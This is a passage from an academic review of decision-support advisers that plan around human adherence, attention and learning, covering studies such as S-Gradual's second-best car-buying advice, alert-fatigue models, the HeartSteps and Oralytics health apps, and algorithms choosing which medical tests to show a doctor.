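The guarantees are far too loose for a human user. With 140 states, three actions and about 20 steps, the bound for UCB-AD exceeds 20 million games, even if a shortfall of one star is acceptable. Learning can be much faster than this worst-case bound, but an adviser for real people would need a good starting estimate, perhaps from earlier users.

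Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, estimate adherence and habits together, for a user about whom the assistant has no earlier data. They make no assumption about why people deviate, whether from mistrust, misunderstanding, preference or inability. The assistant starts with a range of possible users, each with an adherence level and a set of habits, and applies Bayes' rule after every action. The probability that the user takes a suggested action is

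θ + (1 − θ) × (probability of choosing it from habit).

The assistant learns more from seeing a user take the suggested action when the user would rarely have chosen it from habit. Suppose the assistant is unsure whether θ is 0.9 or 0.3. If the user would choose the action from habit with probability 0.2, they will take it with probability 0.92 if θ is 0.9 and 0.44 if θ is 0.3, so seeing them take it is useful evidence. If they would choose it from habit with probability 0.95, the figures are 0.995 and 0.965, and the assistant learns almost nothing. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note the extreme case, in which advice and habit coincide and the user's behaviour doesn't show whether they are following the advice.

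Dieckow and Murena tested their assistant on simulated users crossing a grid towards a target, with landmarks that attracted or repelled them. In a layout with strongly repellent zones, the assistant clearly outperformed one that always suggested the optimal move when adherence was 0.3 or lower, and it matched an assistant that knew the user's parameters from the start. With a user who moved at random, it did about as well as the one that always suggested the optimal move. Its performance dropped most when it greatly overestimated adherence, which supports Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's case for planning around the lowest plausible value.

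### Adherence as a constant

These models plan ahead about the task but treat the person's readiness to follow advice as fixed. The penalty β accounts for annoyance, but in the models an annoyed player remains just as likely to follow the next suggestion.

Holding adherence fixed makes some policies look better than they would be with real users. RFE-β has to give advice before it has learned which advice is good. In the model, the only drawback is the time this takes, but a real person might stop listening to an adviser that was experimenting on them. Fixed adherence also makes it look better to keep recommending the usual treatment when the doctor is unlikely to handle the new one properly. That may be right for the current level of adherence, but it gives the doctor no chance to become familiar with the new treatment.

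Grand-Clément and Pauphilet acknowledge that adherence may rise or fall as people watch the advice succeed and fail. They keep it constant because they expect that a model updating advice and adherence together would be intractable for tasks with many stages, and because a mistaken theory of how trust changes could produce bad advice. They suggest re-estimating the adherence level, θ, from recent behaviour. An adviser that did so would respond to changes in adherence after they happened, without accounting for how its own advice might cause them.

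Dieckow and Murena ran one test in which the simulated user's acceptance decayed exponentially and the assistant could choose to say nothing. The assistant saved its suggestions for critical states. The researchers wrote the decay into the simulation, so the test shows that the method can exploit such a pattern but not that people's acceptance decays this way.

### Intuitive advice, tested on people

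Experiments with people suggest another reason to give second-best advice. In the models, a person is usually as likely to follow a surprising recommendation as an obvious one, but real people often reject advice because it looks wrong. Slightly worse but more believable advice may then do more good, even when each decision is independent of the others.

Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues (2015) developed this idea in *When Suboptimal Rules*, examining when and how far an adviser should depart from the best advice. Levy and Sarne (2016) applied it to people who receive advice repeatedly in *Intelligent Advice Provisioning for Repeated Interaction*. Both studies used a game in which a buyer makes a single offer for a car. The seller knows what the car is worth, while the buyer knows only that every value from $0 to $1,000 is equally likely. The seller accepts any offer above the car's value. The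 buyer can then improve the car, multiplying its value by a known factor x.

Suppose x is 1.5 and the buyer offers $600. The seller accepts only if the car is worth less than $600, so an accepted car is worth $300 on average and $450 after improvement. The buyer loses an average of $150 per purchase, or $90 per offer, since 60% of sellers accept. When x is below 2, every positive offer loses money on average, so the best offer is $0. When x is above 2, the best offer is the full $1,000. Most people find both answers hard to believe. When x is 1.5, they typically offer between $500 and $750, and they still do badly after practice.

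Worse advice can lead to a better result if people are more likely to follow it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a buyer who would offer $600 is advised to offer $0 and accepts that advice a quarter of the time. The expected loss is $67.50. Advice to offer $300 is worse if followed, with an average loss of $22.50, but if the buyer accepts it 60% of the time, the expected loss falls to $49.50. The $300 advice is better as long as the buyer accepts it more than a third of the time.

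According to Levy and Sarne, Elmalech and colleagues' adviser outperformed optimal advice when each person used it once. Levy and Sarne designed two new advisers to test whether this held over repeated use. One of them, S-Gradual, starts with an offer that most people find sensible, $300 when x is below 2 and $700 when it is above. Each time the same kind of game returns, the advice moves $30 closer to the optimal offer. The designers hoped that people who had seen sensible advice succeed would become more open to advice that looked strange.

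The other adviser, S-Aggregate, first asks for the buyer's own offer. It then compares each possible recommendation with that offer across all the values the car might have. Losses count more than gains, and doubling a gain less than doubles its weight. S-Aggregate therefore favours advice that will often turn out at least a little better than the buyer's own choice, so that the buyer seldom regrets switching.

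Levy and Sarne recruited 500 people online and randomly assigned them to five groups of 100. One group had no adviser. The other four each had a different adviser: one that always gave the optimal offer, the adviser of Elmalech and colleagues, S-Gradual, and S-Aggregate. Everyone played 25 games with different values of x and received a bonus that depended on their average profit. Participants with an adviser entered an offer, saw the advice, chose between the two, and then learned what each offer would have earned.

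People using S-Gradual earned 55% to 71% more on average than the other groups. People using Elmalech and colleagues' adviser, which had done best in single use, now earned the least, less even than people playing alone.

| Adviser | Share of advice followed |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | 25% |
| Elmalech and colleagues | 35% |
| S-Aggregate | 37% |
| S-Gradual | 38% |

Three advisers had similar adherence but very different results, so higher adherence alone evidently did not raise profit. In the invented case above, an increase in adherence from 25% to 35% would barely make up for the poorer advice.

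Levy and Sarne found little correlation between profit and satisfaction. The share of people who were satisfied with their adviser was 32% to 50% higher for S-Gradual and S-Aggregate than for the other two. All three second-best advisers also scored higher than the optimal one on whether participants would use the adviser again and whether they would recommend it to a friend. A designer who tunes an adviser on user ratings may therefore not be maximising what users earn.

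The experiment gives some evidence that early advice affected later adherence. By the last few games, S-Gradual was recommending the same offers as the optimal adviser, yet people followed its advice more often. They had not come to understand the game, because their own first offers were no better at the end than at the start. Levy and Sarne suggest that people saw S-Gradual as more competent because its first recommendations had looked reasonable.

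S-Gradual plans ahead only in that its designers wrote its schedule with later games in mind. It does not estimate a user's trust or compute the best path to optimal advice, and another starting point or step size might have worked better. The schedule needs ten steps for each kind of game, so if both kinds appeared about equally often, people saw fully optimal advice only near the end. The comparison of late adherence therefore uses only a small part of the data, and 25 games are too few to show whether the advantage lasts.

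### Narrowing the choice

A designer can avoid relying on people to follow advice by limiting what they can choose, as Straitouri and colleagues did in their wildfire game. Their system rescaled the AI agent's scores for the burning tiles to between 0 and 1 and let the player choose only from tiles whose scores were within ε of the best. At ε = 1 the player could choose any burning tile, and at ε = 0 the agent essentially made the choice. Adding a little random noise to the scores ensured that small changes in ε had only small effects on results.

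This smoothness makes a good margin easier to find. The search algorithm divides the range of ε into intervals and tries the midpoint of each in several games. It then drops intervals whose scores are clearly too low and splits the rest in half. The best margin in the experiment was around 0.1, which left players some choice among the tiles that the agent rated highly.

The players' advantage of about 2% over the AI agent alone may be somewhat overestimated, because Straitouri and colleagues chose the best margin using the same games in which they measured the advantage. They also had no group that saw the agent's recommendation and could reject it, so the experiment does not show that restricting people's choices works better than advising them.

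Restricting a person's choices protects against the kind of harm in the doctor example only if the system also removes the dangerous follow-up. Restriction may also prevent a person who can see that the AI is wrong from acting on that knowledge. The search for ε limits this problem on average, since it can select full freedom if that produces the best scores, but the same margin applies to every state of the game. The method may therefore suit an emergency game better than a profession in which one person is legally responsible for each decision.

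### Whether second-best advice is honest

Levy and Sarne's advisers introduced each recommendation with the words "The best advice I can give you is". Participants would naturally take this to mean that the recommended offer was the most profitable. But when S-Gradual recommended $300 with x at 1.5, its designers knew that $0 was better. "Best advice" could also mean the advice that leads to the best result given how people respond, but the experiment gave participants no reason to read it that way.

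A more substantial defence is that the group with S-Gradual earned more than the group with optimal advice and was happier with its adviser. The optimal adviser was also no better at teaching people the game, so in this experiment honest advice did not give people the understanding that might have made up for lower profits.

But sceptical users gain at the expense of trusting ones, which the averages don't show. With x at 2.5, someone who would follow any advice would earn $250 on average by making the optimal offer of $1,000, but only $122.50 by following S-Gradual's first recommendation of $700. An adviser that estimated each person's adherence, as Dieckow and Murena's does, could give trusting users the best advice and keep the compromise for others. The satisfaction ratings are also weaker support than they seem, because participants did not know the adviser had held back better advice.

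S-Gradual gains trust by first recommending what people already find plausible, so worse advice leads them to rely on it more. This works against calibrated reliance. The designers used the added trust to deliver better advice later, but an adviser with its own interests could use the same method.

The doctor's case is easier to defend. Recommending the established treatment involves no deception if the adviser explains that the new treatment is better only with a follow-up that often goes wrong. The car adviser could be equally open by saying that $0 is the best offer, but that a buyer who insists on bidding will lose less at $300 than at $600. Levy and Sarne did not test such a message. It might persuade fewer people than S-Gradual did, since it begins with the answer they find hard to believe, but it would give trusting users the best advice and still offer sceptical ones a compromise.

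## Staying silent to keep the user's attention

S-Gradual kept people listening by starting with offers they already found sensible. An adviser can also keep people's attention by staying silent when they do not need advice. This approach does not require the adviser to present second-best advice as the best, but people may still miss advice that would have helped.

Frequent unnecessary warnings can lead people to ignore important ones, which researchers call alert fatigue. Steyvers and Mayer give the example of a car that warns its driver about possible collisions when they pull into their own garage, as they have done countless times. They also cite Ancker and colleagues (2017), who studied repeated alerts in software that supports clinical decisions.

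Earlier designs for assistants, such as Horvitz's (1999), weighed the benefit of each interruption against an explicit penalty that someone had to choose. Steyvers and Mayer instead derive the penalty from a model in which unnecessary help reduces a person's attention to later help.

### Engagement as a hidden state

The simulated person makes a series of decisions, each in a familiar or unfamiliar context. Without advice, the person is always right in familiar contexts and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The advice is always right. At each step, the adviser sees the context and either gives advice or stays silent.

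The person's engagement, θ, is the probability that they follow advice when they receive it. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model θ was a constant, but here it changes with experience. A person who ignores the advice decides as they would have done alone. If α is their unaided accuracy in the current context, advice leads to a correct decision with probability

θ + (1 − θ) × α.

Engagement then changes at a rate η, which Steyvers and Mayer set to 0.3.

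| What the adviser does | What the person would have done alone | Engagement at the next decision |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks | Right | Falls to (1 − η)θ |
| Speaks | Wrong | Rises to θ + η(1 − θ) |
| Stays silent | Right | Stays at θ |
| Stays silent | Wrong | Rises to θ + η(1 − θ) |

The second row covers people who avoid a mistake by following the advice and people who make one after ignoring it. Both groups learn that the advice was worth having. The rules assume that people can tell whether they would have been right without help.

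If a fully engaged person repeatedly receives advice in a familiar context, θ drops from 1 to 0.7, then to 0.49 and 0.34. After 20 redundant suggestions it is below 0.001, and the person enters the next unfamiliar context with practically no help from the AI. Advice in unfamiliar contexts rebuilds engagement, on average to 0.21 after one decision and 0.36 after two. But the average levels off at 0.7, because even in unfamiliar contexts the person would have been right 30% of the time without advice.

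The adviser cannot see θ or whether the person followed a suggestion, so the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A mistake after advice shows that the person ignored it, but a correct decision in a familiar context gives no information. The adviser divides engagement into 20 levels and updates the probability of each. It then searches a limited number of steps ahead for the action expected to lead to the most correct decisions, using a discount factor of 0.95.

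### What the planner gains

Steyvers and Mayer first show a single run of 100 decisions in which the context changes every 20 steps. The planning policy gets 91% of decisions right, compared with 85% for constant advice and 77% for constant silence. Steyvers and Mayer do not give the planner the schedule, and set its probability of a context change to 10% at each step. The table shows some of their wider simulations, which vary one setting at a time.

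| Setting | Planner | Always advises | Never advises | How often the planner advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.1% | 50% |
| Unaided accuracy in familiar contexts 90% | 82.5% | 80.6% | 60.1% | 50% |
| Unaided accuracy in familiar contexts 80% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 55.1% | 100% |
| Unaided accuracy in unfamiliar contexts 70% | 89.4% | 88.9% | 85.0% | 50% |
| Engagement changes slowly (η = 0.1) | 87.0% | 80.9% | 65.1% | 50% |

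The advantage of three percentage points at the default setting is weak evidence that planning helps. At that setting, the person is already always right in familiar contexts, so advice there cannot improve the decision. A one-step adviser with a small penalty for speaking would therefore stay silent in those contexts without looking ahead, as in the invented example with two cases. The simulations did not include such an adviser.

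The case of 90% accuracy in familiar contexts is more informative. By staying silent there, the planner allows some mistakes that advice could have prevented, but it still beats constant advice by 1.9 points. A one-step adviser with no penalty for speaking would always speak, so looking ahead changes the decision here and improves the result. At 80% accuracy, the planner always speaks, just as the one-step adviser would.

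The update rules show where the balance lies. If the person would have been wrong alone, engagement rises by the same amount whether or not the adviser speaks. Speaking lowers engagement, relative to silence, only when the person would have been right. Therefore

gain now from speaking = (1 − α) × θ,

expected engagement lost by speaking = α × η × θ.

Staying silent is better if giving advice would lower engagement enough to lose more correct decisions later than it gains immediately. The last column below shows how many later correct decisions a full unit of engagement, from 0 to 1, would have to add for silence to be the better choice.

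| Unaided accuracy in the current context | Gain now | Engagement lost | Value of a unit at which silence breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.30θ | 0 |
| 90% | 0.10θ | 0.27θ | 0.37 correct decisions |
| 80% | 0.20θ | 0.24θ | 0.83 correct decisions |
| 30% | 0.70θ | 0.09θ | 7.78 correct decisions |

If familiar accuracy is 80% and the adviser looks ahead without limit, a unit is worth about 0.91 discounted correct decisions under the equations. That slightly favours silence, so the planner may have chosen to speak because its search is limited.

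Both the gain and the loss are proportional to θ, so θ cancels out of the comparison, and the best choice in this model depends on the context and not on how engaged the person is. At the default setting, a fixed rule to speak only in unfamiliar contexts would be optimal, and it wouldn't need to estimate a hidden state. The planner's behaviour looks much like this rule, since it speaks either about half the time or always.

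The fixed rule should even do slightly better than the reported planner. It would hold average engagement at 0.7, which gives 79% accuracy in unfamiliar contexts and 89.5% overall, compared with the planner's 86.6%. The simulated planner was an approximation, which may explain the difference.

Planning could still help a designer decide whether 90% unaided accuracy is high enough to justify silence. Tracking engagement would matter more if people reacted in a less regular way. Steyvers and Mayer suggest a version in which people permanently give up on the aid once their attention falls below some threshold. An adviser would then need to be much more careful with someone near the threshold than with someone fully engaged.

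### What the model leaves out

The model counts every mistake equally. In the garage example, most warnings are redundant, but the rare collision could injure someone. If a mistake in a familiar context is several times as harmful as one elsewhere, the immediate benefit of speaking grows by the same factor and can outweigh the lost engagement. A designer who decides when the aid should stay silent by maximizing the number of correct decisions could therefore suppress the most important warnings.

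Another favourable assumption is that the advice is never wrong. A real aid sometimes makes mistakes, and users would also disengage because of them, perhaps with good cause. The model cannot distinguish a user who ignores the aid out of fatigue from one who has correctly learned that it is unreliable. Keeping the second user's attention would reduce appropriate reliance.

Steyvers and Mayer state that they have not yet tested their assumptions on behavioural data. The rock–paper–scissors experiment slightly supports the rule that engagement rises after an avoidable mistake, since players who had rejected advice were less likely to reject it again after a loss than after a win. But the experiment did not measure the effect of redundant advice, which the case for silence depends on. Experiments with learned policies that choose a type of assistance do involve real people, but most do not examine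 how often to interrupt.

### HeartSteps and the fading effect of suggestions

Phone apps for health offer better evidence because they contact the same person for weeks. The HeartSteps app suggests physical activity suited to the user's current situation. Klasnja, Smith and colleagues tested it on 44 adults over six weeks in *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2018).

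They ran a micro-randomised trial, which randomises every decision to send a message instead of assigning each person to one treatment for the whole study. Each user picked five times of day for possible suggestions. At each time, the app randomly sent a suggestion to walk, a suggestion to take a break from sitting, or nothing. The researchers then compared how many steps users took in the next 30 minutes with and without a suggestion.

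| Type of suggestion | Average additional steps | Additional steps at the start of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Either type | 35 (14%) | 167 (66%) |
| Walking | 59 (24%) | 271 (107%) |
| Break from sitting | No detectable effect | Not reported |

The average effect of suggestions of either type narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), while the effect of walking suggestions met it (p = 0.02). Both effects were clear at first and then declined. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity* describes a similar pattern among 93 students using another app, DIAMANTE. Sending a message initially added 729 steps a day, but this effect decreased over the six weeks.

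People may have grown tired of the messages, the novelty of the study may have worn off, or people may have taken the easiest opportunities for walking first. These explanations are hard to separate in HeartSteps because the chance of a suggestion stayed the same throughout, so people who had been in the study longer had also received more suggestions.

These explanations imply opposite planning policies. If frequent suggestions cause the decline, staying silent today preserves the effect of a suggestion tomorrow. If the effect fades with time however many suggestions people receive, silence has no such benefit, and the app should send its suggestions early while they still work.

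A micro-randomised trial can help to separate the two because, by chance, some people receive more suggestions than others in any given week. Researchers can compare the effect of a suggestion after several days with many suggestions to its effect after several days with few, at the same point in the study. Randomly assigning people to different message rates for several weeks would be a stronger test, since chance alone produces only modest differences in frequency.

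### A penalty that depends on recent messages

After the first trial, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, designed an algorithm that learns when to send walking suggestions. It replaces hidden engagement with a number that the app can calculate exactly, the recent "dosage" of suggestions. At each decision time, the dosage becomes

λ × previous dosage + 1 if the app sent a suggestion,

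λ × previous dosage if it did not.

The constant λ is between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly old suggestions stop counting. If λ were 0.95, a suggestion would lose half its weight after about 14 decision times, or nearly three days. An app that sent all five suggestions every day would approach a dosage of 20, while one that sent a fifth of them would average about 4.

The core of the algorithm is a one-step learner that estimates how many additional steps a suggestion will produce in the current situation. A pure one-step policy would send the suggestion whenever that estimate was positive. Liao and colleagues instead require it to exceed a proxy for the delayed effect:

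γ × (future value after staying silent − future value after sending).

The two future values come from a simplified MDP in which a suggestion affects the future only through the dosage. Everything else about the next situation, such as where the person is, does not depend on what the app did. If a higher dosage makes later suggestions less effective, the threshold is positive and the app holds back some suggestions that would have helped a little today.

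This algorithm plans for only one feature of the person's state. Full planning would have required it to learn how each suggestion changes every other feature. Step counts are noisy and each user provides only a few decisions a day, so Liao and colleagues chose the simpler method. Trella and colleagues made a similar choice for Oralytics and point out that a bandit algorithm can be viewed as a full planner with a reduced discount factor. A designer may reduce the discount factor deliberately when data are limited, because errors in predicting the distant future then affect the algorithm's choices less, which can improve its long-run results.

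Dosage is easy to measure, but it doesn't distinguish helpful suggestions from unhelpful ones. In HeartSteps, a suggestion that led to an enjoyable walk adds as much to the dosage as one that interrupted a meeting, because, as Trella and colleagues observe, the proxy depends on the app's past actions and not on how the person behaved afterwards. In Steyvers and Mayer's model, by contrast, useful advice raises engagement and only redundant advice lowers it.

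Trella and colleagues also point out that Liao and colleagues did not test the proxy in simulations where suggestions had delayed effects, so it is unclear how much the proxy improves on a plain one-step learner.

A later HeartSteps trial used the dosage variable with 91 people who had stage 1 hypertension. *Did we personalize?* (2023) uses that trial as a case study for a method that checks whether such an algorithm has learned anything real about its users. The check is needed because the algorithm chooses its actions partly at random, so it can seem to have learned a user's preferences when it has only followed a run of chance results.

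Longer trials bring a further difficulty. HeartSteps II, whose protocol is in *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, randomised suggestions over a year. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* used data from ten of its participants, selected partly because less than 40% of their key data was missing. This selection makes sense for fitting a detailed model, but it probably leaves out the people who lost interest most completely, who are especially important for modelling disengagement.

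An app could also ask people about their state directly, but questions interrupt them too. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) studies this in 42 simulated environments, each using data from one HeartSteps participant. The algorithm decides whether to measure and whether to intervene, and both actions can reduce engagement. An algorithm that always measured performed best when measuring had no negative effect, while one that never measured performed best when it did. In that case, an algorithm that measured selectively started slowly but later improved faster.

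### Oralytics

The toothbrushing app Oralytics uses a cruder penalty than HeartSteps, but it depends on the user's behaviour as well as the app's. In Trella and colleagues' design, the target is the number of seconds a person brushes, minus any time spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The algorithm learns from this figure minus a penalty that applies only when it sends a message.

The cost depends on two averages over the last 14 decision times, or one week, with recent times counting more. One average measures brushing and the other the proportion of times the app sent a message. The cost has two parts:

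- 100 seconds if average brushing is above 111 seconds and the app sent messages more than about half the time;
- 100 seconds if the app sent messages more than about 80% of the time, however well the person brushes.

The design reflects the team's belief that good brushers are more likely to find messages annoying. Experts chose the thresholds, and the team selected the two 100-second penalties after simulations. These penalties are large compared with the average of 78 seconds that people brushed in one of the earlier data sets the team used. A message would have to add more than 100 seconds to outweigh its penalty, so the penalty is close to a ban on messages in those situations.

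Across all the simulated conditions, the algorithm performed worst without a penalty, even when Trella and colleagues judged it only by brushing. This suggests that the penalty improves results if people become less responsive to frequent messages. But the simulations did not test whether people respond this way, because the researchers built the loss of responsiveness into the simulated users and triggered it with the same thresholds they used for the penalty. They also had to invent plausible effects for the messages, since the previous brushing studies had sent none.

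*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports how the algorithm worked in a trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Each of the 79 participants took part for 70 days, but a fault in saving data left 72 for the analysis. The algorithm updated its estimates once a week.

The algorithm used one set of estimates for all participants. In simulations built from the trial data, average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with shared estimates and 69.4 seconds when the algorithm learned separately for each person. This difference shows that an app can learn little about an individual from 140 decisions.

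To check whether the algorithm had learned anything real, Trella and colleagues took 16 situations, simulated the trial as if messages had no advantage in each one, and compared the results with the actual trial. The algorithm had learned that messages worked in the evening for people who had brushed poorly, received few messages and not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that messages did not work in the morning for people who brushed nearly well enough, had received messages 45% of the time and had opened the app. In a third situation, the apparent learning was no greater than chance would produce.

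These results show that the algorithm could learn from a small and noisy trial, but not that frequent messages made people less responsive. The algorithm learned from brushing minus the penalty, so its lower tendency to message good brushers may partly reflect the designers' assumption. If the trial used the earlier design's penalty thresholds, the morning situation fell just short of them. But the algorithm fits a linear formula across all situations, so a penalty in one can lower its estimates for neighbouring ones.

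The system also adapted most slowly to people who had lost interest. Every morning, it calculated a new message schedule for the rest of each person's 70 days, but a phone collected the schedule only when the person opened the app. Until then, the phone followed the last schedule it had. This kept the trial running through technical failures, but it also meant that people who stopped opening the app kept receiving messages chosen from old information.

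A message sent at the wrong moment does not help, even if the system estimates engagement well. Oralytics sent its messages before the times users said they normally brushed, so a message was redundant if the user had already brushed. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) uses records from a 70-day trial to compare these self-reported times with times that a system adapts to people's actual brushing. Better timing could prevent some unnecessary messages even if the system does not plan for future engagement.

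The trial had a single arm in which everyone used Oralytics, so it cannot show whether the app improved brushing more than another approach would have, as *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) notes. Because the messages varied randomly, researchers can estimate their immediate effect, but Trella and colleagues left the trial's primary health analysis to later work.

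A randomised controlled trial should compare people who receive coaching from Oralytics with people who don't. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of the registry entry, lists 230 participants, a start in January 2026 and completion in September 2027. According to Veeva's *Personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, the control group will receive ordinary instruction and feedback on their brushing for 19 weeks. The other group will also receive the coaching, in which Oralytics offers small incentives and adjusts the timing, frequency and content of its prompts.

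This trial can show whether the whole programme helps people brush better. To find out whether accounting for future attention helps, researchers would need to compare Oralytics with a version that has no penalty for recent messages. They would also need a third group that received as many messages as the Oralytics group but at random times, because people may benefit simply from receiving fewer messages.

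## Choosing information that teaches the user

Oralytics and HeartSteps plan for whether a person will keep responding, but an adviser can also plan for what the person knows. A doctor who misjudges a medical test will misread its results, and may learn to read them correctly only by using the test and seeing how the patients turn out. An adviser that recommends tests therefore has to choose between those the doctor already reads well and those the doctor should learn to read.

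Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, built a mathematical model of this choice. A doctor sees a series of patients and predicts a number for each, such as the severity of a disease. The true outcome is a weighted sum of n test results, plus a constant that the doctor is assumed here to know. The algorithm knows the true weights, but it only chooses which test results the doctor sees, up to k per patient. The doctor applies their own weights to these results and assumes every unseen result is average.

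### Informativeness and divergence

Write a for a test's true weight and h for the weight the doctor gives it. The results are on a common scale, with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent of each other. The doctor's expected squared error is then

sum of a² over the tests not shown + sum of (a − h)² over the tests shown.

The first quantity, a², is the test's informativeness, or how much error its absence causes. The second, (a − h)², is its divergence, or how much error the doctor's misreading causes. Showing a test replaces its informativeness with its divergence in the sum, so it helps with the present decision only if informativeness is larger, which is true when the doctor's weight lies between zero and twice the true weight. A doctor who gives a test more than twice its true weight, or thinks a bad sign is a good one, predicts better without it.

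The doctor learns about a test only by using it. After m uses, a share φ(m) of the initial divergence remains, where φ starts at 1 and falls towards 0. The algorithm minimises the discounted sum of squared errors.

### Three tests and one bad belief

An example with three tests and a doctor who greatly overrates the first illustrates the trade-off.

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Informativeness | Divergence | Gain from showing it once |
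|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |

For a single decision, the algorithm should recommend tests 2 and 3. The expected error is then 0.0925, with 0.09 from leaving out test 1 and 0.0025 from the user misreading test 3. Test 1 is the most informative, but the user misreads it so badly that adding it raises the expected error to 0.2525, which is worse than the 0.14 with no tests at all.

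Now suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. Showing all three tests leads to a loss of 0.2525 on the first patient and none afterwards. Showing only tests 2 and 3 leads to a loss of 0.0925 on the first patient and 0.09 on every later one, because the doctor never uses test 1.

| Patients seen | Total error with tests 2 and 3 | Total error with all three |
|---|---|---|
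| 1 | 0.0925 | 0.2525 |
| 2 | 0.1825 | 0.2525 |
| 3 | 0.2725 | 0.2525 |
| 10 | 0.9025 | 0.2525 |

If every patient counts equally, all three tests are the better choice from the third patient on. With discounting, the answer depends on γ. A short calculation, which is not Noti and colleagues' own, gives the point at which the two choices are equally good:

0.2525 = 0.0925 + 0.09 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.0925 + 0.09 × γ / (1 − γ).

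This gives γ / (1 − γ) = 0.16 / 0.09, so γ = 0.64. If 1 − γ is the chance that the work ends after each patient, the algorithm should teach the doctor about test 1 when that chance is below 36%, meaning the work lasts for more than about 2.8 patients on average.

Assuming that the doctor learns the true weight in one use favours teaching. By the same calculation, the break-even discount factor is 0.70 if each use removes only half of the remaining gap between the doctor's weight and the true one, and 0.90, or about ten patients on average, if each use removes a tenth.

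### Why the best plan repeats itself

Noti and colleagues prove that in this model there is always an optimal sequence that shows the doctor the same set of tests forever. Starting with tests the doctor understands and introducing difficult ones later therefore never beats the best fixed set.

The proof removes the changes from a plan one at a time, starting with the last, until none remain. Any good plan must eventually settle on one set, because the doctor will in time know every test that keeps coming up, and the algorithm should then show the most informative of these. At the last change, the algorithm shows the doctor set B for one patient and then switches to set A for good. Either the switch should have come one patient sooner or the delay was worthwhile. If it was worthwhile, delaying by another patient is too, since the doctor now reads the tests in B better and has learned nothing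 new about the tests found only in A. The same holds for every later patient, so the plan loses nothing by staying with B forever.

It follows that the algorithm can give each test a single score for being shown every time. Averaged over all decisions with their discount weights, the score is

a² − W × (a − h)², where W = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ φ(t).

W is the average share of the doctor's initial divergence that remains, with early decisions counting more. The best set is the k tests with the highest scores, excluding any with a negative score. Finding it takes little more than sorting the scores, so the time grows in proportion to n log n. With 20 tests and a budget of five, the algorithm sorts 20 scores instead of comparing all 15,504 possible sets of five.

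The formula also shows how patience and learning affect the choice. When γ is 0, W is 1, and the algorithm counts the doctor's misreading in full. As γ approaches 1, W falls to 0 and only informativeness matters. A more patient algorithm therefore picks a more informative set, and a patient enough one always picks the k most informative tests. Faster or earlier learning also lowers W. If two doctors improve by the same steps in a different order, the one who takes the large steps first should get the more informative tests.

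A policy that plans ahead can therefore give the same advice every time. A one-step policy would also repeat itself in this model, because each use makes the chosen tests more valuable to the doctor while the value of the others stays the same. In the example, it would always show tests 2 and 3, and the doctor would continue to overrate test 1. The two policies differ only in which tests they choose at the start, so an observer could not identify the planner by checking whether the advice changes.

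For the same reason, a simple rule can match the planner. Showing the most informative tests the budget allows requires no model of the doctor and is optimal whenever γ is high enough (above 0.64 in the example). The planner's calculation is useful mainly when the adviser will work with someone for a short time or when the person learns slowly.

### Tests with related results

Real test results are often correlated, which undermines the case for showing a doctor the same set of tests each time. A doctor who sees one result can guess another, and will then give the unseen test whatever weight they believe it deserves. A false belief about a test can therefore cause errors even when the doctor never sees its result.

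*Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) proves that when test results are correlated, the best fixed set of tests can be worse than the best plan by an arbitrarily large factor. The proof uses a worthless test that the doctor believes is important and whose results are correlated with those of useful tests. The best plan shows this test once, so the doctor sees that it predicts nothing, and shows the useful tests from then on. A fixed set must either leave the false belief in place or permanently show the worthless test instead of a useful one.

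That example is an extreme one, with immediate learning and a discount factor close to 1. Guan and colleagues also solve a milder case exactly. Two tests are equally important, the doctor initially gives both a weight of zero, and the algorithm can show one per patient. Each use divides the doctor's remaining error about a test's weight by α. The algorithm should keep showing the same test if the correlation between the two is below

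√( (1 − γ) / (1 − γ/α²) ),

and alternate between them if it is above. If α is 1.1, so that each use removes about 9% of the error, this threshold is 0.62 for γ = 0.9 and 0.23 for γ = 0.99. A patient adviser should therefore vary its advice even when the tests are only modestly related.

In simulations with two tests of random importance and γ = 0.99, the best plan had 93% of the total error of the best fixed choice when the correlation between the tests was 0.5, and 53% when it was 0.99. Noti and colleagues' result is therefore a fair approximation when the tests are weakly related but a poor one when they are closely related.

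Guan and colleagues prove that, even with correlation, the best plan first shows a variety of tests and then commits to one set, unless two sets remain exactly tied, as in the symmetric case. In one simulated example, the first phase lasted 49 patients at a correlation of 0.6 and more than 150 at 0.99. When the doctor could see two of three tests at a time, it lasted at most about 24 patients on average.

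Correlation also rules out the quick method of finding the best plan. Guan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Small cases are manageable. With two tests, an algorithm that planned only the first 120 decisions and then repeated its last choice came within about 1% of the best result.

### Choosing after seeing the case

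Noti and colleagues' algorithm picks the tests before anyone knows the results, so it has no basis for choosing different tests for different patients. Many aids already have the whole record and only need to select what to point out. Guo and Spiess (2026) study this situation in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. Their algorithm has access to every feature of a case and highlights a few for a person who cannot take in all of them.

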